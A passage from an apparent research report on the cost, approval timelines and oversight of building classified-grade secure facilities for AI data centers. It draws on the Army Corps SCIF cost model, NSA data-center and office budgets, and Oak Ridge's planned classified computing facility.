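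Delay is expensive if the chips are already in the building. Assuming that $3 billion of an Abilene building's $3.9 billion cost is equipment, and that this equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month costs $50 million. Nine idle months, the length of the last two steps in the slow case, would cost $450 million, about one and a half times the building's registered construction cost.

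The company could avoid most of this loss by getting the building accredited before it installs the racks. This should usually be possible because accreditation applies to the building, although a TEMPEST specialist may want to measure the equipment while it's running. The racks would then sit idle only during the two or three months of system authorization, which would cost $100 million to $150 million.

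### What has changed in ICD 705

A company planning a SCIF also has to guess which version of the rules will apply when the facility opens. Accounts of recent changes conflict. Stolley and colleagues described a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705 that made radio-frequency shielding compulsory in walls, ceilings and doors, and they expected many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild.

The official text doesn't support this. The directive dates from May 26, 2010, and ODNI's later amendment only gives the National Counterintelligence and Security Center its role in running the system, with no mention of new shielding. The detailed rules are in a lower-ranking standard, ICS 705-01, and in the technical specifications, which are still at version 1.5.1. In May 2025 an ODNI official told NISPPAC that the office planned to revise all 14 chapters of the specifications, and in March 2026 contractors were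 still waiting for a new ICS 705-01. The lawyers may have been referring to a draft, or to the stricter rules of particular agencies such as the Navy.

The deadline for existing facilities did change, and more than once:

| Date | Rule for existing SCIFs |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | SCIFs that already have accreditation may keep to their old standards until re-accreditation |
| January 2025 | All SCIFs in the United States must meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028 |
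| End of 2025 | Contractors' plans for meeting the standard are due |
| May 4, 2026 | The National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdraws the requirement for such plans |

The 2028 deadline comes from *Modernizing the Secure Area* by Fisher (2026), who manages facility security at the defense contractor Honeywell Aerospace. He still gave that date in July 2026 and didn't mention the May withdrawal. Cushman & Wakefield interprets the withdrawal as ending any uniform deadline, with each sponsor now setting its own. Only the planning requirement has clearly been withdrawn, so the owner of an older SCIF would be wise to ask its sponsor whether the 2028 deadline still applies. INSA, an association of intelligence contractors, reports that agencies have already moved to review their older accreditation decisions.

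For a new AI site, the coming revision matters more than the old deadline. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned that currently accredited facilities won't be exempt from future requirements, so a data hall approved under version 1.5.1 could need changes soon after it opens.

Officials have discussed at least two changes that could be expensive. The government is developing a tool to assess TEMPEST risk, and contractors fear that it will rate almost every site as high-risk. ODNI has also considered requiring all SCIF construction workers to be US citizens, which would exclude the permanent residents whom an accrediting official can accept today. When a contractor asked in March 2026, ODNI's representative didn't know whether the requirement was still under consideration. On a campus with thousands of workers, it could shrink the labor pool considerably.

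### Oversight after approval

Government inspectors continue to oversee contractors after accreditation and clearance, and they have many other sites to visit. GAO examined DCSA's part in this oversight in April 2026. Its findings cover the oversight of contractors that do classified work in general, rather than SCIF accreditation alone, which is the responsibility of the intelligence agencies.

DCSA conducted more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. DCSA therefore did about 37% of the reviews that a 12-month cycle would require, or about 55% of those that an 18-month cycle would require. The reviews and other reports revealed 815 security violations that year, and more than 1,000 known vulnerabilities remained open.

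Staffing probably explains much of the gap. In fiscal 2025, DCSA had 329 people in the field for industrial security, barely more than in 2021, or one for every 38 cleared facilities. The agency spent $163 million on this mission and roughly eight times as much on vetting people. All 12 focus groups that GAO held with regional staff criticized a center DCSA had set up in 2019 to take work off the regional offices, partly because the center had too few people.

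A large AI campus would count as only one or a few facilities but could generate far more work than most, because it would keep adding racks and networks. DCSA's staff could become a bottleneck for any approvals that go through the agency. Government reviewers might not visit for two years or more, which is also a security problem. A company that wants to keep out the most capable intelligence services shouldn't count on reviewers to notice its mistakes.

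Since January 2026, DCSA has again let contractors that follow its procedures approve their own open storage areas. In this program, an open storage area is a secure room for classified material outside the SCI compartments, and Fisher describes it as the most common kind of secure area. Early reports from contractors were very positive. If an AI company's government work doesn't involve SCI, this route could be much faster than getting a SCIF accredited.

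### Proposals in Congress

To spare small companies from building their own secure facilities, Congress created a pilot program in Section 874 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. Under the program, small firms and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's classified systems. In March 2026 contractors were still asking which organizations had joined. The program might suit an AI start-up with a few researchers on a classified project. For frontier training, the equivalent would be a cloud company that ran an accredited data hall for several developers.

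Representatives Ryan and Wittman introduced a newer bill on accreditation, the House of Representatives' *H.R. 6326* (2025), on November 28, 2025. According to the summary in CongressDocket's *To accelerate accreditation and access to sensitive compartmented information facilities for industry*, the Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after enactment to send Congress a plan to speed up the accreditation, construction and use of commercial SCIFs. The bill wouldn't directly change any accreditation rule.

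Under the bill, the plan would have to cover several ideas:

- **Parallel work.** Officials would recommend ways to review the security plan, build the facility and install the computers at the same time.
- **Templates.** Companies that used a standard design might skip part of the plan review.
- **Delegated review.** Trained military personnel with the sponsor's approval might review security plans and drawings.
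- **Shared facilities.** A shared commercial facility would count as a valid workplace for every type of classified work that the Defense Department authorizes.
- **A central digital platform.** Companies would submit and track their documents in one place, and AI would help check the plans.

Parallel work would probably help an AI campus most. Running the early reviews alongside construction could cut up to 12 months from the slow timeline above. But it would bring back some of the risk seen in Moscow, because a company that builds before anyone has approved its security plan may have to tear part of the building down. Templates look safer, and they would suit AI developers because a campus like Abilene has eight nearly identical buildings.

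The Secretary of Defense also can't impose the plan on the CIA or other intelligence agencies outside the department, though the bill requires the Secretary to consult other agencies.

The House referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee the day it was introduced. It was still there in June 2026, according to an unofficial tracker, PolicySoup's *H.R. 6326 (119th) Bill Overview*. Unless Congress passes it or adds its text to another bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

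## The Army Corps of Engineers' cost model for secure space

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives the most detailed public formula for what alarms, shielding, watchers and stronger walls add to the cost of a secure facility. The bulletin is meant for military planners who need a rough budget before anyone has designed the building. It expired in October 2014, but it includes every factor, so anyone can rerun the model with newer prices.

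### The formula

The model starts with the price per square foot of an ordinary administrative building, adjusted to the size and location of the SCIF. The planner chooses one option for each of five attributes, adds up the factors, and multiplies:

Added cost per square foot = baseline × (size + threat + TEMPEST + location + labor)

The planner does this once for construction and once for "security administration", which seems to be mostly the labor of guarding and watching the construction.

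| Attribute | Option | Construction | Security administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 5,000 sq ft | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| | 5,000 to 50,000 sq ft | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| | Over 50,000 sq ft | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Threat | Category I: critical or high, or a highly vulnerable building | 0 | 0.90 |
| | Category II: high, but with low vulnerability | 0 | 0.70 |
| | Category III: low or medium | 0 | 0.50 |
| TEMPEST | Shielding | 1.00 | 0.20 |
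| | No shielding | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Location | United States | 0 | 0 |
| | Friendly foreign country | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| | Unfriendly foreign country | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Labor | United States | 0.10 | 0 |
| | Abroad, security staff nearby | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| | Abroad, security staff must travel | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Shielding is by far the largest construction item, adding as much per square foot as an entire ordinary office costs. The 0.30 for an unshielded SCIF covers the sound protection it still needs. The threat category affects only the amount of watching, not the walls, and the three categories have "observation levels" of 25%, 12.5% and 9%. The Corps doesn't define these levels, but if they mean watchers per worker, the highest is close to the 30 watchers per 100 workers that the Soviets used in Washington.

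### The two worked examples

The American example is a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a 43,400-square-foot brigade headquarters, with no shielding and the lowest threat category. The factors add up to 0.80 for construction and 0.90 for security administration. Multiplied by the baseline of $252.40 per square foot, they add $201.92 and $227.16 per square foot, or about $1.5 million and $1.7 million for the whole SCIF. The headquarters would cost $7.0 million without these additions, so securing 17% of its floor space raises the price by 46%.

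In the other example, the same SCIF is in a friendly foreign country with security staff nearby. The factors rise to 1.00 and 2.10, and the additions rise to $252.40 and $530.04 per square foot, with most of the increase paying for personnel.

For a large, shielded building in an unfriendly country, with the highest threat level and security staff who have to travel, the factors would be 1.90 and 3.20. Multiplied together, they would make the building cost about six times as much as an ordinary office. This is roughly consistent with the threefold gap in cost between the American and British embassies in Moscow, because only the upper floors of the American embassy were for sensitive work and the British embassy was not an ordinary office.

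The $252.40 figure is almost certainly a forecast for October 2014 rather than a 2012 price. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Appendix A, Part I and II (Building and Support Facilities)* (2012), a price list for budget planners, lists an ordinary 65,000-square-foot office at $201 per square foot, at the prices expected for that date. Scaling this to 7,500 square feet with the list's size factors gives about $253.

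### What replaced the model

The Defense Department (DoD) doesn't seem to have published a direct successor to the Corps' model. The text of DoD's June pricing guide (DoD, 2026) has no factor for SCIFs, and the guide excludes alarm installation, preparation for electronic security systems, and cybersecurity from its standard building prices. DoD's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) describes a similar chain of multipliers, but these are for things such as size, location, inflation and technical complexity. For security costs, DoD's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) refers planners to a general manual on protecting military buildings.

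The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *SAS Standard Design Program Areas* lists a division or corps headquarters, which includes SCIF space, at $487 per square foot. That is only about 5% more than the current DoD method gives for an ordinary office of the same size, so the price probably leaves out most of the extra cost of the secure rooms. Planners presumably now budget for SCIF features separately.

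### A large American site

An AI data hall of more than 50,000 square feet would be in the top size bracket. Its factors are 0.70 for construction and 0.80 for security administration without shielding at low threat, rising to 1.40 and 1.30 with shielding at the highest threat. The threat categories come from the rules for foreign sites, so using the highest one in the United States is an assumption, meant to represent a site that a top intelligence service is targeting.

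With the example's baseline, the total additions are $379 and $681 per square foot. These figures are too high for a large site, because large offices cost less per square foot than small ones and the model requires a baseline that matches the building's size. For a SCIF the size of one Abilene building (484,960 square feet), the 2012 price list gives a baseline of $185 per square foot, and the additions fall to $277 and $499.

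These figures are difficult to convert to 2026 dollars. The price list includes the Tri-Service Military Construction Program Index, with a 2012 forecast of about 1.8% inflation a year. Extending that rate to October 2026 raises the October 2014 prices by 24%.

Actual office prices have risen much faster. DoD's example price for a 45,000-square-foot office was $503 per square foot in October 2021, which its escalation factor of 1.1062 raises to $556 in October 2026. That is about 2.7 times the 2012 list price for an office of the same size. Inflation probably explains only part of the rise, because DoD bases its prices on recent contracts, which also reflect newer building standards.

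| Baseline office | Baseline per sq ft | Added cost, no shielding, low threat | Added cost, shielding, highest threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 sq ft, October 2014 prices | $252 | $379 | $681 |
| Same, raised to October 2026 by the 2012 index | $313 | $469 | $845 |
| 484,960 sq ft, October 2014 prices | $185 | $277 | $499 |
| Same, raised to October 2026 by the 2012 index | $229 | $344 | $619 |
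| 484,960 sq ft, from DoD's newer office price, October 2026 | $512 | $768 | $1,382 |

The last row follows the model most closely, but it assumes that security costs have risen as fast as office prices. If office prices rose partly because of energy rules, for example, the last row is too high. The row above it is probably too low because it relies on an old forecast.

Securing one whole Abilene building would add between $372 million and $670 million, based on the figures in the last row. That is more than the building's registered construction cost of $292 million, but well below the price of the chips inside. A real budget would also need reserves. DoD's method allows 20% for design uncertainty on a unique and highly complex building and 5% for surprises during construction, and its example adds 6.5% for supervision. Together these would raise the construction part by about a third.

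### Is the security line too high?

Security administration makes up about half of the added cost in each case. An American site might need much less of it, because it needs surveillance technicians only if the accrediting official requires them. Lynch and Heup (2024) say in a Navy briefing, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, that the technicians should be paid from operating funds, although the command may choose to include them in the construction budget. A published construction budget may therefore leave out their cost.

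A rough check also suggests that the model overstates the cost of watching a very large project. If 7,000 tradespeople worked at Abilene for the full 29 months of construction, with one watcher for every 11 workers (the 9% level) at $250,000 a year each, the campus would spend about $380 million on watchers, or $48 million per building. The model gives $199 million per building for the same threat level. At the 25% level, the rough check gives $132 million per building and the model gives $323 million.

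Without any security administration, the additions in the last row would fall to $358 per square foot unshielded and $717 shielded. These figures are more plausible for a site where the accrediting official doesn't require surveillance, but a company that took the threat from top intelligence services seriously would probably want some surveillance anyway.

### Market prices

Property and construction advisers quote prices for finished SCIFs. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) gives $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran, an accounting and consulting firm, puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000.

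These are total prices, whereas the model gives only what security adds to the price of an ordinary building. Multiplying $1,000 by the area of a data hall would therefore overstate the security premium, because the result would include the price of the ordinary building.

The model's result excludes the baseline cost of the office, so we have to add it before comparing the result with Plante Moran's $500 per square foot. For a new 65,000-square-foot SCIF without shielding, the office costs $537 per square foot in October 2026 and the construction additions cost $376, for a total of $913. Security administration at low threat would raise the total to $1,342. Both totals are far above Plante Moran's figure, which is lower than even the $537 that DoD's method gives for an office of that size with no secure rooms.

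The most likely explanation is that many market prices are for SCIFs inside existing buildings, which already have foundations, a roof and outside walls. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a vendor of secure facilities, says using an existing building is typically the cheapest way to build a SCIF. Military buildings may also cost more than commercial ones.

The market figures are rough, and neither source explains how it arrived at them. Actual project budgets, such as those for the NSA's data centers, are a better test of both the market prices and the model.

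### Why large SCIFs cost less per square foot

In the model, cost per square foot falls with size because both the size factors and the baseline get smaller. With the American example's other settings and October 2014 prices, the additions are about $513 per square foot for a 3,000-square-foot SCIF, $429 for 7,500 square feet, and $302 for 65,000.

Some costs hardly depend on size. Every SCIF needs a secure main door, an alarm system, a design and someone to oversee construction. Adamo Security, another vendor, points out that cutting a SCIF from 600 to 300 square feet doesn't halve the price. A massive building needs more exits and sensors, so these costs do grow with size, but more slowly than floor area. Strategic Solutions Unlimited slightly overstates the point when it says that such items cost the same in a shipping container and a massive building.

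A larger building also needs less outside wall for each square foot of floor, which helps lower its cost per square foot. A square 5,000-square-foot office with 10-foot walls has about 0.57 square feet of outside wall per square foot of floor, while the Abilene building has about 0.17. The cost of the roof and floor per square foot doesn't fall in this way.

Putting several secure areas inside one perimeter also saves money. DoD advises planners to consider merging separate SCIFs because a combined SCIF needs less infrastructure, fewer alarms and less accreditation work, and is cheaper to maintain.

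Contractors on large projects can also share expertise. After earthquakes damaged a Navy base at China Lake, California, in 2019, the Navy planned nearly 330,000 square feet of secure space there under 14 contracts. According to Dahms and Cartagena, who worked on the program, one security director answered questions from all the contractors, so a solution on one project could help the next. Two of the companies built a mock-up where tradespeople could practice before working on the real walls. Dahms and Cartagena say that security raised costs "well above conventional construction" but give no price per square foot.

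They do give a price for the conductive tape that seals the seams in foil shielding, which is more than $500 per 100-foot roll. If the foil came in four-foot strips, the roof of one Abilene building would need about 121,000 feet of tape, costing roughly $600,000. That would be a tiny part of the total cost of shielding, most of which is probably for labor, special doors and filters.

The model's savings from size stop at 50,000 square feet, where its top bracket starts. DoD's size factors for ordinary offices level off at about 137,000 square feet. The model therefore assigns the eighth identical building on a campus the same security cost as the first, although an experienced crew with an approved design should be able to secure it for less.

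### Why an office baseline may mislead for a data hall

The model uses an office baseline even when the SCIF is in another kind of building, which avoids inflating security costs when the building is expensive for other reasons. In the 2012 price list, a 21,000-square-foot data-processing center costs $328 per square foot, about 40% more than an office of that size. The list mentions raised floors and special temperature and humidity controls for the center, but these don't make locks or alarms more expensive. Using the data center's price as the baseline would inflate every security cost by about 40%.

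But the factors probably reflect SCIFs where people work at desks. An accrediting official who treated a data hall as a non-discussion area could drop most of the sound protection. If that removed the whole 0.30 for an unshielded SCIF, it would save $154 per square foot, or about $74 million for one Abilene building.

Power and cooling have the opposite effect. Abilene has about 210 watts of computing equipment per square foot, many times what an office uses. The electricity has to enter through the secure perimeter, and the heat has to leave through it. In a shielded hall, the power lines also need filters, whose cost depends more on the megawatts than on the floor area. Yet for halls of the same size, the model gives the same price whether the racks draw 10 kilowatts each or 100.

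Charging by area also exaggerates the savings from a smaller perimeter. If a company secured only 100,000 square feet of data halls (an assumed figure) in an Abilene building, the model's additions would fall from $372–670 million to $78–141 million. The company would save on roof, floor and walls, but nearly all the power and cooling would still have to cross the smaller perimeter.

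## The NSA's data centers and secure buildings in Utah and Maryland

Real budgets are a useful check on the Corps' factors, which are estimates for planners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, has built both data centers and offices, the two kinds of building a secure AI developer would need. Their costs need to be considered separately because a data center's price depends mostly on its power and cooling, while an office's depends mostly on its floor area.

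### What the Utah Data Center cost

In May 2009, the NSA asked Congress for money to build the Utah Data Center. *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates* calls for 30 megawatts of computing load, with infrastructure that could support 65. It also calls for "Tier 3" reliability, meaning staff can take any power or cooling unit out of service without stopping the computers. The request covers floors, generators, chilled water and fire suppression, but not computers.

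DatacenterDynamics reported that the NSA requested $800 million for the first phase of a $1.6 billion plan. The agency expected to award the contract by May 2010 and finish by March 2013. The Department of Defense's *FY 2011 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* lists a second installment of $398 million. The two amounts total about $1.2 billion, which matches the figure in NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011), which announced the start of work on January 6, 2011. Later press reports put the price at $1.5 billion or $1.7 billion, perhaps because they counted some of the equipment.

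The NSA described a facility of one million square feet. According to Army Technology, 100,000 square feet are data hall and the other 900,000 are technical support space and offices. A further 500,000 square feet hold facilities such as a substation, fuel storage and a visitor control center. The contract therefore cost $1,200 per square foot of the one-million-square-foot facility, but $12,000 per square foot of data hall. A data center's price per square foot means very little unless the source states which floor area it used.

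Price per watt is a more useful measure. Army Technology gives a power requirement of 65 megawatts, which makes the price about $18 per watt. If the contract paid for only the 30 megawatts in the original request, the price was $40 per watt.

### The electrical faults in Utah

The first serious electrical fault happened on August 9, 2012, so the builders had electrical equipment running within 19 months of the groundbreaking. Nine more faults followed by September 2013. They were arc faults, in which current jumps through the air between conductors and causes an explosion. One project official compared them to "a flash of lightning inside a 2-foot box", according to *Meltdowns Hobble NSA Data Center*, the Benton Institute's summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation.

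Data Center Knowledge reported that each fault caused up to $100,000 in damage and that the contractors spent more than 50,000 hours investigating. Ten such faults would cause at most $1 million in damage, less than 0.1% of the contract. A year's delay with the chips already installed would cost an AI company $600 million, at the $50 million a month assumed earlier for idle equipment in one Abilene building.

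Government officials and contractors disagreed about the cause of the electrical failures. A specialized Corps team reported that the project had bypassed regular quality controls in design and construction to save time, according to KSL's *Electrical failures confirmed at NSA data center*. Corps staff also found problems with the air-handling system for cooling the computers, according to Construction Dive. None of these reports attributes the problems to a security requirement.

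The center's opening date is less clear. In July 2013, officials still planned to open it on October 1. Route Fifty's *Meltdowns zap NSA's giant new data center* (2013) predicted that the faults would delay operations by a year, which would mean about October 2014. The Benton Institute's wording could also mean that the year had already passed. That is less likely, because it would put the original opening in about October 2012, before the completion date in the first budget request. WBUR's *NSA Says It Has 'Mitigated' Meltdowns At Utah Data Farm* reported that the agency had dealt with the problem, but the NSA doesn't seem to have announced when the computers started running.

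### High Performance Computing Center-2

The NSA's next large data center was at Fort Meade, the Maryland army base where the agency has its headquarters. In its *FY 2012 Military Construction Project Data* (2011), the Department of Defense requested authority to spend $861 million on the center, starting with $30 million. AFCEA's *Fort Meade to Build New High-performance Computing Center* reports that the builders won a $565 million fixed-price contract to design and build it by September 1, 2015. The other $296 million presumably covered reserves, supervision, utilities and separate contracts.

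By the groundbreaking on May 6, 2013, the completion date had moved to 2016. NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013) gives a total area of 600,000 square feet, including 70,000 square feet of computer space, and predicts that about 6,000 workers will take part in the project. It gives no power figure.

The table converts both contract prices to 2026 dollars using annual price growth of either 2.5%, roughly the rate of general inflation, or 4.5%, which is closer to the rise in construction costs. The conversion assumes that the Fort Meade price dates from 2012.

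| | Utah Data Center | High Performance Computing Center-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price at the time | $1.2 billion | $565 million |
| Total floor area | 1,000,000 sq ft | 600,000 sq ft |
| Data hall | 100,000 sq ft | 70,000 sq ft |
| Per sq ft of total area, 2026 dollars | $1,780–2,430 | $1,330–1,740 |
| Per sq ft of data hall, 2026 dollars | $17,800–24,300 | $11,400–14,900 |
| Per watt, 2026 dollars | $27–37 (at 65 MW) | Unknown |

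If equipment accounts for $3 billion of an Abilene building's $3.9 billion cost, as assumed earlier, the rest comes to about $9 per watt. Utah cost three or four times as much per watt, but most of the difference probably didn't come from security. The NSA paid for high reliability, extensive office and support space, and its own water treatment plant and fuel stores, for a site much smaller than an AI campus. An AI developer could leave out many of these and still build a secure data hall.

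### Offices built entirely as SCIFs

The NSA's newer buildings at Fort Meade are a closer guide to the cost of secure construction itself. The agency is replacing old and leased offices with large operations buildings on its East Campus. Its budget forms specify SCIF standards for the entire structure of Buildings 4 and 5, and for a smaller operations and records center. All three also have backup power and raised floors for cabling.

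The figures below come from NSA's *FY 2024 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2023) and *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025). The price of the building alone excludes parking, roads, utilities, reserves and supervision. For the records center, it covers only the operations wing.

| | Building 4 | Building 5 | Operations and records center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 857,335 sq ft | 760,000 sq ft | 339,043 sq ft |
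| Building alone, per sq ft | $573 | $751 | $669 |
| Same, 2026 dollars | $640–700 | $800–830 | $750–820 |
| Total project | $802 million | $965 million | $359 million |
| Total per sq ft | $935 | $1,270 | $1,059 |
| Same, 2026 dollars | $1,050–1,150 | $1,350–1,410 | $1,180–1,290 |
| Furniture, security and IT, bought separately | $137 million | $193.5 million | $36.4 million |
| Special costs, such as clearances and escorts | $15.4 million | $10.0 million | $8.8 million |

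The 2026 prices use the same two inflation rates, applied from each contract date. These prices are slightly too high if the NSA had already allowed for inflation during construction.

An ordinary office of this size costs $512 per square foot by the Defense Department's current method. Building 4 costs 25 to 37% more than that, and Building 5 costs 56 to 63% more. The Corps model predicts that secure construction adds 70% without shielding and 140% with it. Raised floors, backup power and full basements account for some of the actual difference, so the NSA seems to be paying well under the model's price for its secure construction. The forms list "architectural shielding" among the protections against attack but don't specify whether it blocks radio signals.

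The model underestimates the budget for a smaller project. In 2011 the Department of Defense budgeted $17.3 million for a 40,000-square-foot office addition at Quantico, Virginia, with about 75% of the floor area built as a SCIF. The budget was $434 per square foot, more than twice the $201 that the Corps listed a year later for an ordinary 65,000-square-foot office. The model predicts that a building that is three-quarters SCIF would cost only 60% more than an ordinary one. Local prices may explain part of the gap, but the comparison also supports the model's assumption that security costs more per square foot in small buildings.

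The model differs most from the NSA's budgets on personnel costs. For a building the size of Building 5, the model would add about $311 million for security administration, even at the lowest threat level. The NSA budgeted $10 million for special costs, which include clearances and the time workers lose to escort rules. In all three projects, these special costs are between 1 and 2.5% of the total.

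The $10 million probably leaves out the construction surveillance technicians, whom the NSA may pay from operating funds, as the Navy recommends. A FedOps notice for a neighboring Cyber Command building mentions moving the technicians' trailers, so they do work on the East Campus. A company that copied the $10 million into its own budget could therefore underestimate its costs.

### Why the prices rose

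The prices of these buildings rose quickly during planning, and the records center is the clearest case. NSA's *FY 2023 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2022) lists it at $299 million, and a year later it was listed at $359 million for the same floor area. The price of every part of the main buildings, from ordinary offices to humidity-controlled storage, rose by 21.5%, and so did the special costs. A new security rule would have affected some parts more than others, so the NSA must have applied a general price increase.

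The planned size of Building 5 has fallen while its price has risen. In February 2020 the NSA planned 950,000 square feet, according to NSA's *FY 2021 Military Construction Project Data* (2020). By March 2022 the plan was 816,000 square feet for $756 million, and it is now 760,000 square feet for $965 million. The total price per square foot has risen by 37% since 2022. In October 2024 the NSA added the last $80 million without changing its detailed estimate of $885 million, so the form doesn't show what the extra money is for.

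Cyber Command's new building will cost even more, with a budget of $1.34 billion for about 750,000 square feet and 2,400 people. That is about $1,790 per square foot, or $559,000 per person. The budget also covers more parking, road improvements and a pedestrian bridge to Building 5.

The NSA also requested $500 million in 2025 to buy a secure campus it rents in San Antonio, Texas, with six facilities that include a data center, offices and a warehouse. Excluding reserves and supervision, the price is $447 million for 953,000 square feet and about 100 acres, or $469 per square foot. That is well below the $751 per square foot for Building 5 alone, although construction is cheaper in San Antonio and these buildings aren't new.

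As a tenant, the NSA depends on the owner to renew the lease, and it wants to rule out a future foreign owner. An AI developer that rents its data halls has similar reasons to worry. Buying can take years. The NSA started preparing the purchase in December 2023 and planned to complete it in September 2026.

### Yearly funding

Congress usually funds these projects in yearly installments, called increments in the budget forms. It first authorizes the whole project, which caps the total cost, and then appropriates money each year, roughly as the builders need it. In the *FY 2027 Budget Estimates* from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), Cyber Command requests authorization for $1.34 billion but an appropriation of only $98 million for the first year.

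Building 4 received $104 million, $378 million and $315 million in three successive years. Its spending plans suggest that the installments didn't delay the work, because planned spending always stayed below the money available. For example, the builders planned to have spent about $74 million of the first $104 million by February 2023, when the second installment was due.

Building 5 had less slack in its funding schedule. The NSA planned to receive $365 million in the second year but got $265 million, and it had to add a fourth installment of $180 million. Under its 2023 spending plan, the smaller sum would have run out in early January 2026, about a month before the builders could use the next installment. The 2025 form still lists the original completion date of November 2028, so the NSA evidently didn't expect a lasting delay. A late budget from Congress would be a bigger risk. A private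 developer that had all its money at the start would avoid both problems.

### Where the time went

The next table counts from the NSA's first budget request for each project. Apart from Utah's possible extra year, it uses planned completion dates.

| Project | First request | Request to start of construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Data Center | May 2009 | 20 months | 33 months, or 45 with a year's delay | 53–65 months |
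| High Performance Computing Center-2 | February 2011 | 27 months | 32–43 months | 59–70 months |
| Building 4 | May 2021 | 22 months | 36 months | 58 months |
| Operations and records center | May 2021 | 18 months | 39 months | 57 months |
| Building 5 | March 2023 | 16 months | 52 months | 68 months |

All five projects take about five years, and the offices took longer than the table shows because the NSA started designing them 13 to 19 months before its first request. Work also continues after construction ends. More than a third of the money for Building 4's furniture and equipment comes in fiscal 2028 and 2029, at least 18 months after the planned completion date. The forms don't give dates for accreditation.

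Government budgeting and contracting account for much of the period before construction. In Utah the NSA missed its May 2010 target for the building contract by four months. McAlvain's *Utah Data Center* dates the selection of the builders to September 24. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *High Performance Computing Center* (2012) gives May 31, 2012, as the due date for bids on the Fort Meade computing center, which was more than a year after the budget request.

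A road project on the East Campus helps separate the effects of procurement from those of building security. The NSA is widening a road less than two miles long, which involves no building or accreditation. Design started in January 2024 and construction was due to start 26 months later, in March 2026, compared with a gap of 31 months for Building 5. The road's price also rose, from $18 million in the 2023 plan to $26.6 million in 2025, and its design finished more than a year late. The comparison is imperfect because workers on the road also need escorts, but it suggests that a secure building adds only a few months to the government's normal preparation time.

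Clearances could add to the wait, though builders can sometimes obtain them while the design is being finished. Building 4 had 11 months between the contract and the start of construction, which is longer than the 243-day average for an industry Top Secret clearance. Building 5 had one month, so its first cleared workers would have needed to hold clearances already.

The effect of security on construction time is harder to estimate. Escorts and searches slow people down, but the forms list only their cost. If we assume they slowed work on Building 5 by a tenth, they would account for about five of its 52 months. The building's size probably matters more, since it has several storeys, a full basement and a million square feet of parking.

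In Utah, power problems probably caused the largest delay. If the center opened in October 2014, they took up 12 of the 65 months, compared with 20 for budgeting and contracting and 33 for planned construction. A commercial developer could skip most of the 20 months, and AI companies now build much faster than the NSA did. But the Corps team's finding about quality controls suggests that it is risky to rush the electrical work to make up for time spent on a security review.

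The NSA's next project, a planned secure office in Utah, will test how much stricter rules on workers add to cost and lead time. The agency plans to fund it with $471 million in three installments starting in fiscal 2027. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers requires every contractor and subcontractor employee on the project to be a US citizen, because they all need clearances. Up to five builders can reach the final round, and bids were due on August 17, 2026, according to the Corps' *USACE SPK DB Construction*. An earlier notice, the Corps' *USACE SPK Design Build (DB) Construction, NSA-U Consolidation Mission Facility, Utah* (2025), allows 1,310 days for design and construction. Under that schedule, if the Corps signs a contract at the end of 2026, the builders would have until about August 2030.

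## Oak Ridge's classified computing facility, and replacing chips without losing accreditation

The NSA designed its data centers more than a decade ago, before a single rack could draw over 100 kilowatts. A newer government project is closer to an AI data center. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a research center in Tennessee that the company UT-Battelle manages for the US Department of Energy, is planning a classified Government Computing Facility with roughly the power capacity of one Abilene building. The laboratory expects to replace the computers during the building's life. Each replacement can require the site to repeat some of the approvals it needed before it opened, so a secure AI site may lose time to approval every few years.

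### The planned building

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's fact sheet *Government Computing Facility* describes a building of about 329,000 gross square feet with 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. A two-storey data center will have two data halls on the upper floor and the mechanical and electrical equipment below. An adjoining three-storey wing will house operators and researchers. The building will follow ICD 705, and its design allows for "technical refresh", meaning replacing hardware.

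Oak Ridge would therefore put 70 to 100 megawatts into about two-thirds of the floor area of an Abilene building, offices included. The laboratory doesn't say whether the figure covers only the computers. If it includes cooling and other overhead, those could account for a sixth to a third of it. The laboratory doesn't name the customer either, but it calls the work a "strategic partnership project", the Energy Department's usual term for work its laboratories do for outside customers.

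The total cost isn't public. In a contract notice, Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimates the construction contract at $200 million, or about $610 per square foot. That is less than the $800 to $830 per square foot, in 2026 dollars, that the NSA is paying for an office building at Fort Meade. It is also only $2 to $3 per watt, while the Abilene buildings cost about $9 per watt without their computing equipment. The Oak Ridge facility would cost $630 to $900 million at Abilene's price and $1.9 to $3.7 billion at the Utah Data Center's price.

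The $200 million contract probably covers only part of the work, perhaps the structure or a first phase with some of the power. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Senior Project Controls Staff Member* (2026), a January job notice, mentions a "phase 1" but doesn't describe it or any later phase. The hire would help develop the project's cost and schedule baseline, so the laboratory may not have had a firm budget then.

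The schedule has slipped a little. Hill, Shillings and colleagues (2025), in *Architect-Engineering Design Support Opportunities*, expected the concept design in December 2025 and a $20 million design agreement in April 2026. Oak Ridge National Laboratory later listed that agreement at up to $25 million, with an award in July. It planned to invite construction bids in October 2026 and choose a builder in March 2027.

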